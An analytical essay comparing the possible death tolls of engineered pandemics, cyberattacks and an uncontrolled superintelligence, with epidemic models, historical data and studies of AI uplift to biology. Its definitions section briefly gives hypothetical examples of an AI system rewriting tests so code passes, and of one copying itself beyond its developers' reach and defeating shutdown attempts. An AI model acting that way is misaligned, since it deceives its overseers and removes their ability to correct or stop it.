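# Biological, cyber and loss-of-control catastrophes: how their harms compare and whether uncertainty calls for caution

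## The argument and the terms it uses

The study of global catastrophic risk covers events that could seriously damage human life worldwide. Its older subjects include asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics and nuclear war. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn attention to three more: a disease engineered to spread or kill more effectively than natural ones, a cyberattack on the computers behind power, water or payments, and an AI system that is far more capable than any human and that its makers can no longer control. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026), a newspaper article from September 2026, discusses bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and runaway AI together. According to the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), debate over the plausibility of the worst scenarios had intensified by then because several executives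 had endorsed slowing AI development for safety reasons.

A common argument compares these dangers and draws a practical conclusion. It has four premises:

1. An engineered disease or a cyberattack could do very large harm, but the harm would stop somewhere short of everyone.
2. The harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence has no such stopping point.
3. Nobody can rule out an uncontrolled superintelligence.
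4. People should take extreme caution against a loss without a stopping point whenever they cannot rule it out.

The conclusion is that people should be extremely cautious about superintelligence. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are enough to reach it. Premise 1 adds only that superintelligence deserves more caution than disease or cyberattack. Someone who thinks an engineered disease could also kill everyone can still accept the conclusion, and can call for extreme caution about such diseases too.

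### What each premise needs

The claim that disease and cyberattack have limits is about mechanisms, so epidemiology, the history of plagues and the engineering of power grids all bear on it. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that a disease could cause extinction only if it reached nearly all humans and killed or sterilised them at extremely high rates. Specialists cited in the review consider extinction from an engineered agent extremely unlikely, though they do not exclude it. According to *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, even the most damaging cyberattacks would fall well short of causing extinction, but an attack could open the way to biological weapons or nuclear arsenals. The limit on cyberattacks therefore holds only for the attack by itself.

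The claim about superintelligence rests on causal reasoning about what such a system could do, what it would have reason to do, and whether people in remote places would stay out of its reach. No past cases can support the claim, because nobody has built a superintelligence. ÓhÉigeartaigh calls loss of control the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction, but also reports that many research leaders find it highly unlikely. Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, uses simple arithmetic to argue that extinction would not be easy to bring about. Deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive, a little over eight billion, so "no stopping point" in the premise can sensibly mean only that nothing would halt the harm before it reached that limit, and that nobody could repair it afterwards.

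"Nobody can rule it out" can mean either that no one has proved the event impossible or, more strongly, that the evidence leaves a probability too large to neglect. The weaker claim is true, but no one has proved that a particle collider can't destroy the Earth either. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, put the objective risk from colliders at probably zero and still ask how confident anyone can be of that. If the weaker claim were enough, premise 4 would require extreme caution about physics experiments too. The argument works better with the stronger claim, but that claim needs evidence to support it. More evidence may not come in time. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, warns that the answers will arrive only when it is too late to use them.

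Premise 4 says what people ought to do, so no measurement can establish it. It needs a decision rule and a defence of that rule against its rivals. It also needs a definition of "extreme caution", since a longer round of safety tests and a worldwide ban would impose very different burdens. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) also starts from uncertainty and high stakes but reaches a milder conclusion. Gowers admits to not knowing how much to worry and wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. This reasoning supports more research, but a further argument is needed to justify extreme caution.

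### The terms

A catastrophe is an event that kills about a million people or more, or does comparable damage. One example is the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed somewhere between 17 million and 100 million people.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. This definition follows *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013), which applies the term to risks that threaten humanity's entire future. It includes some disasters with survivors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of a totalitarian regime so stable that nobody could ever remove it. Whether a disaster that killed most people, but not all, would qualify depends on whether the survivors could rebuild. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, observed, however, that some specialists use "existential" only for events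 that lead directly to extinction and call everything smaller "global catastrophic".

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether "loss" should mean a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. If a disaster left humanity with a one-in-a-thousand chance of recovering, a good future would still be possible, so in one sense the potential would survive, but nearly all the expected value would be gone.

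A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A system that outdid the best biologists, programmers, generals and negotiators at their own jobs would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can do nothing else. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, use a slightly stricter definition that covers "any cognitive work", and caution that authors in the field use non-equivalent definitions.

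Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, such as by asking a chatbot for help making a virus more contagious. The system may work exactly as its designers planned. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a programmer might ask a system to repair some code so that it passes a set of tests, and the system might rewrite the tests instead. Nobody intended harm, and the programmer can still undo the damage.

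Loss of control means that AI systems act against what people want and people have no clear way to regain control. An example would be a system that copied itself to computers its developers could not reach and defeated each attempt to shut it down. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Gradual loss might happen if governments and firms handed decisions to AI systems one at a time until they could no longer take those decisions back.

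Under these definitions, the argument compares different kinds of things. Disease and cyberattack are means of doing harm, while a superintelligence would be an agent that uses means, possibly including those two. Limits on what a terrorist group can do with a pathogen therefore may not apply to a superintelligence.

Expected loss is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. Gowers gives the example that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. That figure is 0.001 times a population of more than eight billion, so the cut must be 0.1 percentage points. If the probability were 10% and fell by 0.1% of that value, the expected number of lives saved would be about 800,000. Baum (2009), reviewing Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, uses "risk" to mean this product of probability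 and magnitude, and notes that an unlikely catastrophe can therefore still be a substantial risk.

A 10% chance of losing 80 million people and a 0.1% chance of losing eight billion both amount to eight million expected deaths. Anyone who thinks the second is worse must be considering something besides expected deaths.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Many writers use "risk" only when the odds are known, as with a fair die, and "uncertainty" when nobody has odds of that kind. Each face of the die has a probability of one sixth, which a few thousand throws would confirm, so a gambler who must pay $60 whenever a six comes up can calculate an expected loss of $10 a throw.

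Most large dangers lie somewhere between the known odds of a die and complete ignorance. Asteroids are fairly close to the die, because craters record past impacts and telescopes track the objects that might cause the next one. Bostrom and Cirkovic reason that if impacts had come once in a thousand years on average, with no trend, a scientist would have good grounds for putting next year's chance at about 0.1%. By tracking 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, astronomers have lowered the estimated chance of such an impact in the coming century to 1 in 120,000, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh. By contrast, Bostrom and Cirkovic hold that no rigorous scientific method can assign a probability to a serious biological attack within ten years.

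Superintelligence is even less like a die roll, where the probabilities are known. ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguishes three obstacles to a robust estimate of extinction risk: the event may be extremely rare, it may have no precedent, or it may depend on several trends that interact. Superintelligence would have no precedent, and its effects would also depend on how companies, armies and governments responded to each other. The result is deep uncertainty, meaning that the evidence does not establish what the probabilities are.

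People give probabilities even under deep uncertainty. Irving, an AI safety researcher, believes there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks this habit: when there are too many considerations to keep in one's head, "why not just make up a number". The mockery is fair if someone presents the number as a measurement, but the number can still be useful as a report of how strongly a person believes something, for instance in checking whether that person's other opinions fit with it. However, two well-informed people can reach very different figures from the same evidence, and there are no repeated trials to show which of them is wrong.

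Bostrom and Cirkovic defend acting on beliefs of this sort. They write that a cave may be empty and still be unsafe for a visitor who does not know whether a lion is inside. They add that studying only measurable dangers would mean ignoring many of the largest ones. But being unable to rule out a lion is not enough reason to stay out, since the same reasoning would apply to every cave. Staying out makes sense if the expected harm of going in outweighs the expected benefit, and to judge that, the visitor needs at least a rough idea of how common lions are and what the cave has to offer.

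### A ladder of severity

Published definitions of catastrophe set very different death thresholds. The lowest threshold in common use is one million deaths, which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put to the experts they surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Chin refers to several million. Bostrom and Cirkovic count ten million deaths as a global catastrophe and 10,000 as too few, and deliberately leave the range between vague. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and practised forecasters about the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

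Grey and Segerie also set their threshold at about a tenth of humanity, but they count the people affected, not the people killed. Their historical examples include the 1918 influenza, which killed only 1% to 5% of the world's population, too few to qualify as a catastrophe under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Readers therefore cannot directly compare the probabilities of "catastrophe" in these works.

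| Deaths | Share of people now alive | What lies at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 | A major earthquake |
| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 | Threshold of Saeri and colleagues |
| 10 million | 1 in 800 | Threshold of Bostrom and Cirkovic; the 1918 influenza killed more |
| 800 million | 1 in 10 | Threshold of the Forecasting Research Institute |
| 5 billion | 6 in 10 | A high estimate for nuclear war between Russia and the United States, mostly through famine |
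| Over 8 billion | Everyone | Human extinction |

The nuclear estimate is disputed because other modellers expect less soot and a milder famine. If it is right, the last step on the ladder, from five billion deaths to everyone, is the smallest in proportion. It less than doubles the toll, whereas the step from one million deaths to ten million multiplies it by ten.

### Deaths, money and permanence

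Most definitions offer a sum of money as an alternative to a number of deaths, but the implied amount per death varies widely. Bostrom and Cirkovic match ten million deaths with $10 trillion, or $1 million per death. Saeri and colleagues match one million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death, and warn that their anchors may not be equivalent. The Forecasting Research Institute also has a lower threshold, for a major harm event, which matches 50 deaths with the same $100 billion, or $2 billion per death. Nobody intended these pairs as exchange rates, but they show that no accepted conversion exists and that a purely financial disaster can be counted as a "catastrophe" in the statistics.

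The choice of scale can reverse a ranking. In one hypothetical comparison, a cyberattack freezes payments across a continent, costs $300 billion and leads to 500 deaths, while a disease kills two million people in poor countries and costs $50 billion. The disease is 4,000 times worse by deaths, but the cyberattack is six times worse by money. A third hypothetical case is a world government that AI has made impossible to remove, which takes power with little bloodshed and keeps the economy growing. It ranks last on both scales, yet it is the only one of the three from which humanity could never recover.

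Permanence is thus a third scale, and an existential catastrophe is a point on it. Extinction is also at the top of the deaths scale, which makes the two scales easy to confuse. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* describes a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly each would suffer) and its probability. Bostrom's later book with Cirkovic extends scope to generations not yet born, which brings permanence into the assessment. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge that how much permanence adds depends on how much weight one gives to the lives of people who do not yet exist.

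## How many people an engineered disease could kill

An epidemic's death toll is the number of people the disease could reach, multiplied by the share of them who catch it and the share of the infected who die. If a disease reaches a city of one million, infects half the residents and kills 1% of those infected, 5,000 people die. The worry is that engineering could push both shares close to 100% in the same disease.

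### From the first case to the final toll

The share of people infected depends largely on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. If R is above 1, cases multiply. Cases stop growing before everyone has been infected, because patients increasingly meet people who have already had the disease.

A textbook relation links R to the final share infected, z. Over the whole epidemic, each person has on average R × z contacts that could pass on the disease. If those contacts fall at random, the probability that a given person has none is e^(−Rz), where e is about 2.718. People with no such contact escape infection, so:

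1 − z = e^(−Rz)

For R = 2, the solution is z ≈ 0.80. In a population of eight billion, that means 6.4 billion infections. If 1% of those infected die, the disease kills 64 million people.

| R | Share infected | Deaths if 1% of the infected die | Deaths if 50% of the infected die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 14 million | 0.7 billion |
| 1.5 | 58% | 47 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2 | 80% | 64 million | 3.2 billion |
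| 3 | 94% | 75 million | 3.8 billion |
| 5 | 99.3% | 79 million | 4.0 billion |

Raising R from 1.1 to 2 more than quadruples the number of deaths, but raising it from 3 to 5 adds only about 6%, because a disease with an R of 3 already infects nearly everyone. Deaths also rise in proportion to the share of infected people who die.

Extinction is very hard to reach in this model. Suppose R is 5 and the disease kills 99% of the people it infects, which is far worse than any pandemic on record. About 56 million people would never catch it and another 79 million would recover, leaving roughly 135 million survivors. Many of them might die later if farming and medicine collapsed, but the disease would have stopped spreading. An attacker could also target the survivors by other means, which RAND has analysed for the case of a hostile AI.

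The relation assumes that people mix at random and never change their habits. But someone who sees the same family and colleagues every day soon has nobody new to infect. In simulations of pandemic conditions, *Repetition in social contacts* found that allowing for repeated contacts lowered the share infected by about 25% to 45% for diseases resembling influenza, and by 60% to 85% for those resembling COVID-19. The table's figures are therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast.

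### What holds the toll down

When people hear of a deadly disease, they stay at home, and governments close schools and borders, which lowers R. In the table, lowering R from 2 to 1.1 would save 50 million lives if the disease kills 1% of the people it infects. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) cites modelling in which COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries if nobody had tried to contain it.

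Immunity also lowers R. If half the population is immune to a disease that would otherwise have an R of 2, each patient infects one other person on average, and the epidemic can't grow. Vaccines create this immunity without the illness, but they protect only people who receive them before catching the disease, so a fast epidemic can do most of its damage before people are vaccinated.

A disease that quickly kills or disables its hosts may have less chance to spread. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists this trade-off among the reasons to doubt that a disease could cause extinction, along with the need to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection and treatment. However, the trade-off comes from natural selection, and an engineered disease need not follow it.

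Remoteness may protect fewer people than expected. Humphreys (2018) reports in *The influenza of 1918* that the virus reached the most isolated human communities and made a third of the world's population ill. Small populations have also suffered far heavier losses than any continent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that European diseases reduced the Massachusett people by 86% and the Western Abenaki by 98%. These groups had no immunity, and several diseases could arrive at once. Disease has even wiped out species, mostly amphibians but also a rat species on Christmas Island. These cases show that disease does not always leave survivors, though it can reach everyone in one region much more easily than eight billion people across every continent.

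### What past epidemics and attacks have done

The Black Death of 1347 to 1352 is the usual example of a disease that killed a large share of a continent. A common estimate is half of Europe's population, or about 50 million people. Historians reached it by applying death rates from regions with good records to regions without them. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, checked this method against pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 present-day countries. Fields need workers, so a region that lost half its people should have less cereal pollen in the sediment of the following century. Cereal pollen fell sharply in some regions, but in others farming held steady or even expanded. The losses in well-documented places are therefore a poor guide to the rest of Europe.

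Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza differ by a factor of more than five. Nivel's *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global deaths* (2018) uses mortality statistics from the period to estimate 15 million deaths in 1918 and 2.5 million in 1919, and rejects any figure above 25 million as unrealistic. *Updating the accounts* (2002) argues that the recorded figures are probably well below the true toll, because many deaths went unregistered or were misdiagnosed. Humphreys cites recent estimates of 50 million or more.

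Death rates from the same virus also varied more than 39-fold between places, from Denmark at the low end to central India, where 7.8% of the population died, according to an analysis reported by Infection Control Today. The researchers linked mortality to income and estimated that an equally virulent strain would have killed about 62 million people in 2004. That happens to be close to the 64 million in the worked example.

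The best measure of COVID-19's death toll is excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The larger figure, about 0.3% of the world's population, includes people who died because hospitals were overwhelmed.

Deliberate attacks have killed far fewer people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a review that counted 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014. Only one, the anthrax letters of 2001, caused deaths, and it killed five people. States have done more damage. Eleven countries ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and historians list 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000. Japanese attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, but one of them started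 a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

This record is evidence that such attacks are hard to carry out. It is much weaker evidence of how bad an attack could be, because no attacker is known to have released a disease that then spread around the world. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think that non-state groups have so far lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe. Some have had the motive. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, sought biological weapons to cause human extinction.

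### Why the average epidemic is a poor guide

Epidemic death tolls have a fat tail, meaning that very large epidemics are rare but still account for much of the expected loss. In a thin-tailed distribution such as human height, one more adult barely changes the average of a large sample, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000, while the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death, including its victims outside Europe, accounts for well over a third of all the deaths. Without it, the mean would drop to about three million. A researcher who compiled such a list in 1300, before the Black Death, would have badly underestimated the danger even with correct arithmetic.

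Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to the largest epidemics. Under a power law, the number of epidemics that kill more than x people falls in proportion to x^(−α). Their estimate implies an α of about 0.62, so epidemics ten times as deadly are only about four times as rare. Each tenfold range of death tolls therefore adds about 2.4 times as many expected deaths as the range below it, and the mean would be infinite if tolls had no upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb capped tolls at the world's population and put the mean at seven million instead of 4.9 million.

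A simple explanation for this pattern is contagion. An outbreak that doubles 20 times produces about a million cases, while one that doubles 30 times produces about a billion. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that growth rates can have a thin tail even though the resulting death tolls do not. Car accidents do not multiply this way. Cirillo and Taleb therefore object to comparing epidemics with car accidents by their average death tolls, and they want policy to focus on the largest plausible epidemic.

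The power law is open to dispute. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, whose mean is always finite, fits them equally well. The power law held up only for the 21 largest epidemics, and its exponent changed with the cut-off. Cirillo and Taleb's margin of error is also wide enough to allow for a finite mean.

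This disagreement matters less for policy than it might seem. Both curves imply that the historical record probably understates the expected toll of a future epidemic, because the rarest and largest epidemics have mostly not happened yet. With the parameters that Corral reports, and a cap of eight billion deaths per epidemic, the mean toll is about 14 million, nearly three times the average in the record.

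Marani and colleagues used a different data set, with 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, and had death counts for 182 of them. They measured intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and again found a fat tail, with an exponent of 0.71. They then combined this curve with the number of outbreaks in recent decades to estimate how often large epidemics should now occur:

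- An epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza should come about once in 879 years.
- One at least as intense as COVID-19 should come about once in 129 years.
- One as intense as COVID-19 might have been without any restrictions has about a 17% chance of occurring within a century.

These figures reflect *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), which lowered the last of them from 38% to 17%. People still cite the 38% figure. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which Marani and colleagues think is possible in the coming decades, the 17% would rise to 44%.

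None of these curves can show whether a disease could kill everyone. The worst epidemic in the data killed perhaps 150 million people, and a curve that fits well up to that point may not hold for a toll fifty times larger. Remote populations and natural resistance might keep the toll well below eight billion. Cirillo and Taleb describe pandemics as a potentially existential risk, but their upper limit is the world's population, and their data do not show that a disease could kill that many. The data sets also provide little evidence about engineered pandemics, since they are overwhelmingly records of natural disease.

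### Estimates for engineered pandemics

The most direct estimates of how many people could die come from studies of laboratory accidents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a risk assessment estimating that an escaped natural influenza strain could kill 4 million to 80 million people. Others have suggested that some modified strains could kill up to a billion people, more than a tenth of humanity.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction in three ways. The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 1 in 4,600 a year. The second started from the chance that research on dangerous pathogens would cause a pandemic, through accident or misuse, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would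 end in existential catastrophe. The result was between 1 in 62 million and 1 in 1.25 million a year. The third extended power laws for the death tolls of past terrorist attacks and wars up to five billion deaths, and assumed that a tenth of such disasters would lead to extinction. The result was about 1 in 700,000 a year for terrorism and 1 in 2 million for biological warfare.

The highest of these figures is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their numbers first guesses and describe the 1-in-10,000 assumption as somewhat arbitrary. The extrapolation from past attacks is no more reliable, because it infers the odds of five billion deaths from incidents that mostly killed a handful of people. It also ignores changes in technology, which might make attacks easier or improve defences. The estimates are useful mainly for showing how much the results depend on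 untested assumptions.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that this uncertainty should not reassure anyone. If a probability is estimated at one in a million, the true value can't be much lower in absolute terms, but it could be much higher. This is a fair reason to distrust very small estimates, though it doesn't by itself show how much higher the risk is.

### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria, which do not exist, are the strongest candidate for a biological danger without the usual limits. Many biological molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural DNA is always right-handed, and the amino acids that make up proteins are left-handed (Stanford University, 2024). A mirror bacterium would reverse both.

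In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror organisms and called for broad discussion of how to proceed (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). The group included two Nobel laureates and some researchers who had been working towards mirror cells. One of these researchers, Kate Adamala, told Scientific American that the consequences could include irreversible ecological damage (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

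Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. Two signatories, writing in Think Global Health, say that mirror bacteria could resist many of the mechanisms of human immunity. Mirror organisms could spread quickly across the world, cause fatal infections in people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction, according to the 300-page technical report behind the warning, which McCarty and Moorhouse summarise in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

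If this is right, several limits on ordinary epidemics would not apply. The relation between R and the final share infected holds only if people catch the disease from each other and survivors become immune. An organism that lived in soil and water could spread without human contact, so staying at home or living on a remote island would offer much less protection. The epidemic would not end when few people were left to infect. Damage to crops and wildlife could also kill people who never caught the infection.

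Each step of this argument is a prediction about an organism that nobody has observed. A mirror bacterium might struggle to find food it could digest, since most nutrients come from organisms of the usual handedness. McCarty and Moorhouse acknowledge that the risks are uncertain, and argue that it is best not to find out. This argument is easier to accept here than in many other cases, because the scientists are asking people to give up one line of research that has not yet produced anything.

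There also seems to be time before mirror bacteria can be made. Adamala thinks that no unforeseeable breakthrough is needed and that the remaining steps could already be listed. In the article for Think Global Health, the two signatories expect mirror bacteria to become possible within 10 to 30 years. In a follow-up article, *The story of mirror life* (June 2025), the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak says the technology is probably still some way off, and the article gives a range of 10 to 50 years. Szostak also signed the original warning, so these later statements clarify the group's position but are not an independent check on it.

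The possibility of mirror life weakens the premise that no disease could kill everyone. The premise remains plausible for diseases that resemble known ones, but it does not extend to every organism people might one day build.

### Whether AI makes an attack more likely

AI could enable more people to attempt an attack by helping novices do what only specialists can do now. It might also raise the worst possible death toll if it helped specialists do things that nobody can do now. Most of the published evidence concerns novices.

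*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial, which took place in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for work with viruses. The developers' safety filters for such topics were switched off.

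Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. People with AI got further on most of the intermediate steps, and in a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial benefit. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

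Only nine people finished, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. It is still evidence against the idea that AI had already turned most novices into competent virologists by mid-2025. However, models have improved greatly since then, and people have become better at using them. We also can't infer from the result how much AI would help specialists, who would know which questions to ask and could spot a wrong answer.

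Most evidence on how much AI helps experts comes from written exercises. In tests that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable. These gains may shrink in the laboratory, as they seem to have done for novices. No comparable laboratory trial has tested experts, and this gap is serious because experts start much closer to being able to cause harm.

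Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

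Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, that result puts the experts' own estimate at five times their baseline. But in the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices gained little from models chosen for their strong results on biology tests. The experts may therefore have overestimated what reaching that level would mean in practice.

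*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by individuals acting alone. If AI gave another 10% of science graduates the necessary skills and also helped them plan, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. With a fat-tailed distribution, that average is the least reliable part of the calculation, because one very large epidemic could kill more people than centuries of smaller ones.

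Some developers have acted without waiting for better evidence. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by more than 100 experts published in February, warned that safeguards were still not keeping pace with the technology.

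The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed thought safeguards could remove most of the risk added by AI. They put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to do advanced work with viruses. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also prevented users from bypassing the safety limits on their models and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Screening would also work against an attacker who used no AI.

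## How many people a cyberattack could kill

Cyberattacks almost always harm people indirectly, by stopping something they depend on, such as a hospital's records, a city's water pumps or the payments that keep food moving to shops. The death toll depends mainly on how many of these services fail together and how long repairs take. A hospital that loses its computers for an afternoon may only have to postpone some appointments, but if the surrounding region also loses electricity for a month, patients may die for lack of dialysis, oxygen or clean water.

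### How an outage leads to deaths

The most direct measurements come from studies of ransomware, which locks an organisation's computers until it pays. In *Hacked to Pieces*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied 74 ransomware attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. They used claims records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, to compare the attacked hospitals with others in the same state.

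During an attack, doctors may lose access to patient files and scans, and ambulances may have to go elsewhere. Attacked hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths rose by 34% to 38%, according to the published study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The security company ThreatDown quotes an estimate that the attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

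These numbers are uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, one comparison found a rise of only 21%, which was borderline statistically significant, and deaths within 30 days of discharge did not rise. But the effect was larger (36% to 55%) in attacks that forced hospitals to divert ambulances or delay care, as one would expect if the attacks were the cause. Individual deaths are much harder to attribute to an attack. SecureWorld (2024) describes a lawsuit over a baby who died after a hospital attack, in which the hospital denied responsibility and the parties settled out of court.

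Nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths there. Hospitals can absorb patients this way only if their own computers still work. About 4% of American hospitals suffered an attack during the study period. If every hospital had suffered one, roughly 1,000 to 1,700 Medicare patients would have died at the same death rate. The toll would probably be higher if all the attacks came at once, because patients would have nowhere else to go, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to reach a million.

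### A worked example

A long power cut could kill far more people than an attack on hospitals alone, because water pumps, refrigerators, petrol stations and card payments all need electricity. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that there were about 90 extra deaths when New York lost power for about a day in August 2003, or about 11 per million residents.

Suppose an attack cuts off power to an entire country of 100 million people and causes 10 extra deaths per million people on the first day, or 1,000 in total. If each later day is as bad, total deaths rise in proportion to the length of the outage. But each day could be worse than the last, as hospital generators run out of fuel and stored food spoils. If daily deaths rise by 1,000 every day, total deaths after n days are 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2.

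| Length of outage | Deaths if the daily toll stays at 1,000 | Deaths if the daily toll rises by 1,000 each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 week | 7,000 | 28,000 |
| 1 month | 30,000 | 465,000 |
| 3 months | 90,000 | 4.1 million |

Doubling the length of an outage doubles the deaths if the daily toll is steady, but almost quadruples them if the toll rises each day, so the speed of repair matters much more in that case.

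Most of the inputs are guesses. The first-day figure comes from one city in one summer, and a blackout in a cold winter could be deadlier. No evidence supports the daily increase of 1,000, which accounts for nearly all of the 4.1 million deaths. The example also assumes that the whole country stays without power and that no help arrives.

Puerto Rico offers a rough check. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the island's power grid in September 2017, and some residents had no electricity for months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the end of February 2018, or about 900 per million people. Over the same period of about 160 days, a steady toll of 10 deaths per million per day would have added up to 1,600 per million, while a daily toll that rose by 10 per million each day would have added up to almost 130,000 per million. The estimate is much closer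 to the steady toll, even though it includes people killed by the storm itself. But power returned gradually, and ships and aircraft brought fuel, food and generators. The steeply rising toll is more plausible in a disaster so widespread that nobody outside can help.

### What cyberattacks have cost so far

In 2017, the malicious software WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, according to the National Audit Office, and led to thousands of cancelled appointments. Ghafur and colleagues (2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but found no difference in mortality.

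NotPetya followed a month later. It began in Ukraine, spread through company networks in many countries and halted the shipping firm Maersk's operations worldwide. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $10 billion in damage.

| Event | What stopped | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Shipping, factories and offices in many countries | Over $10 billion |
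| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Medical billing and some prescriptions across the United States | About $2.5 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at hospitals and airlines | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies alone |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | British car production for five weeks | $2.5 billion |
| Binance, 2026 | No essential service | $6.3 billion stolen |

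The CrowdStrike failure was an accident caused by a faulty update to a security program, but it shows what happens when very many organisations rely on the same software. Insurers call this accumulation risk, meaning that one event can lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Cloud computing creates a similar dependence, because three companies provide more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure.

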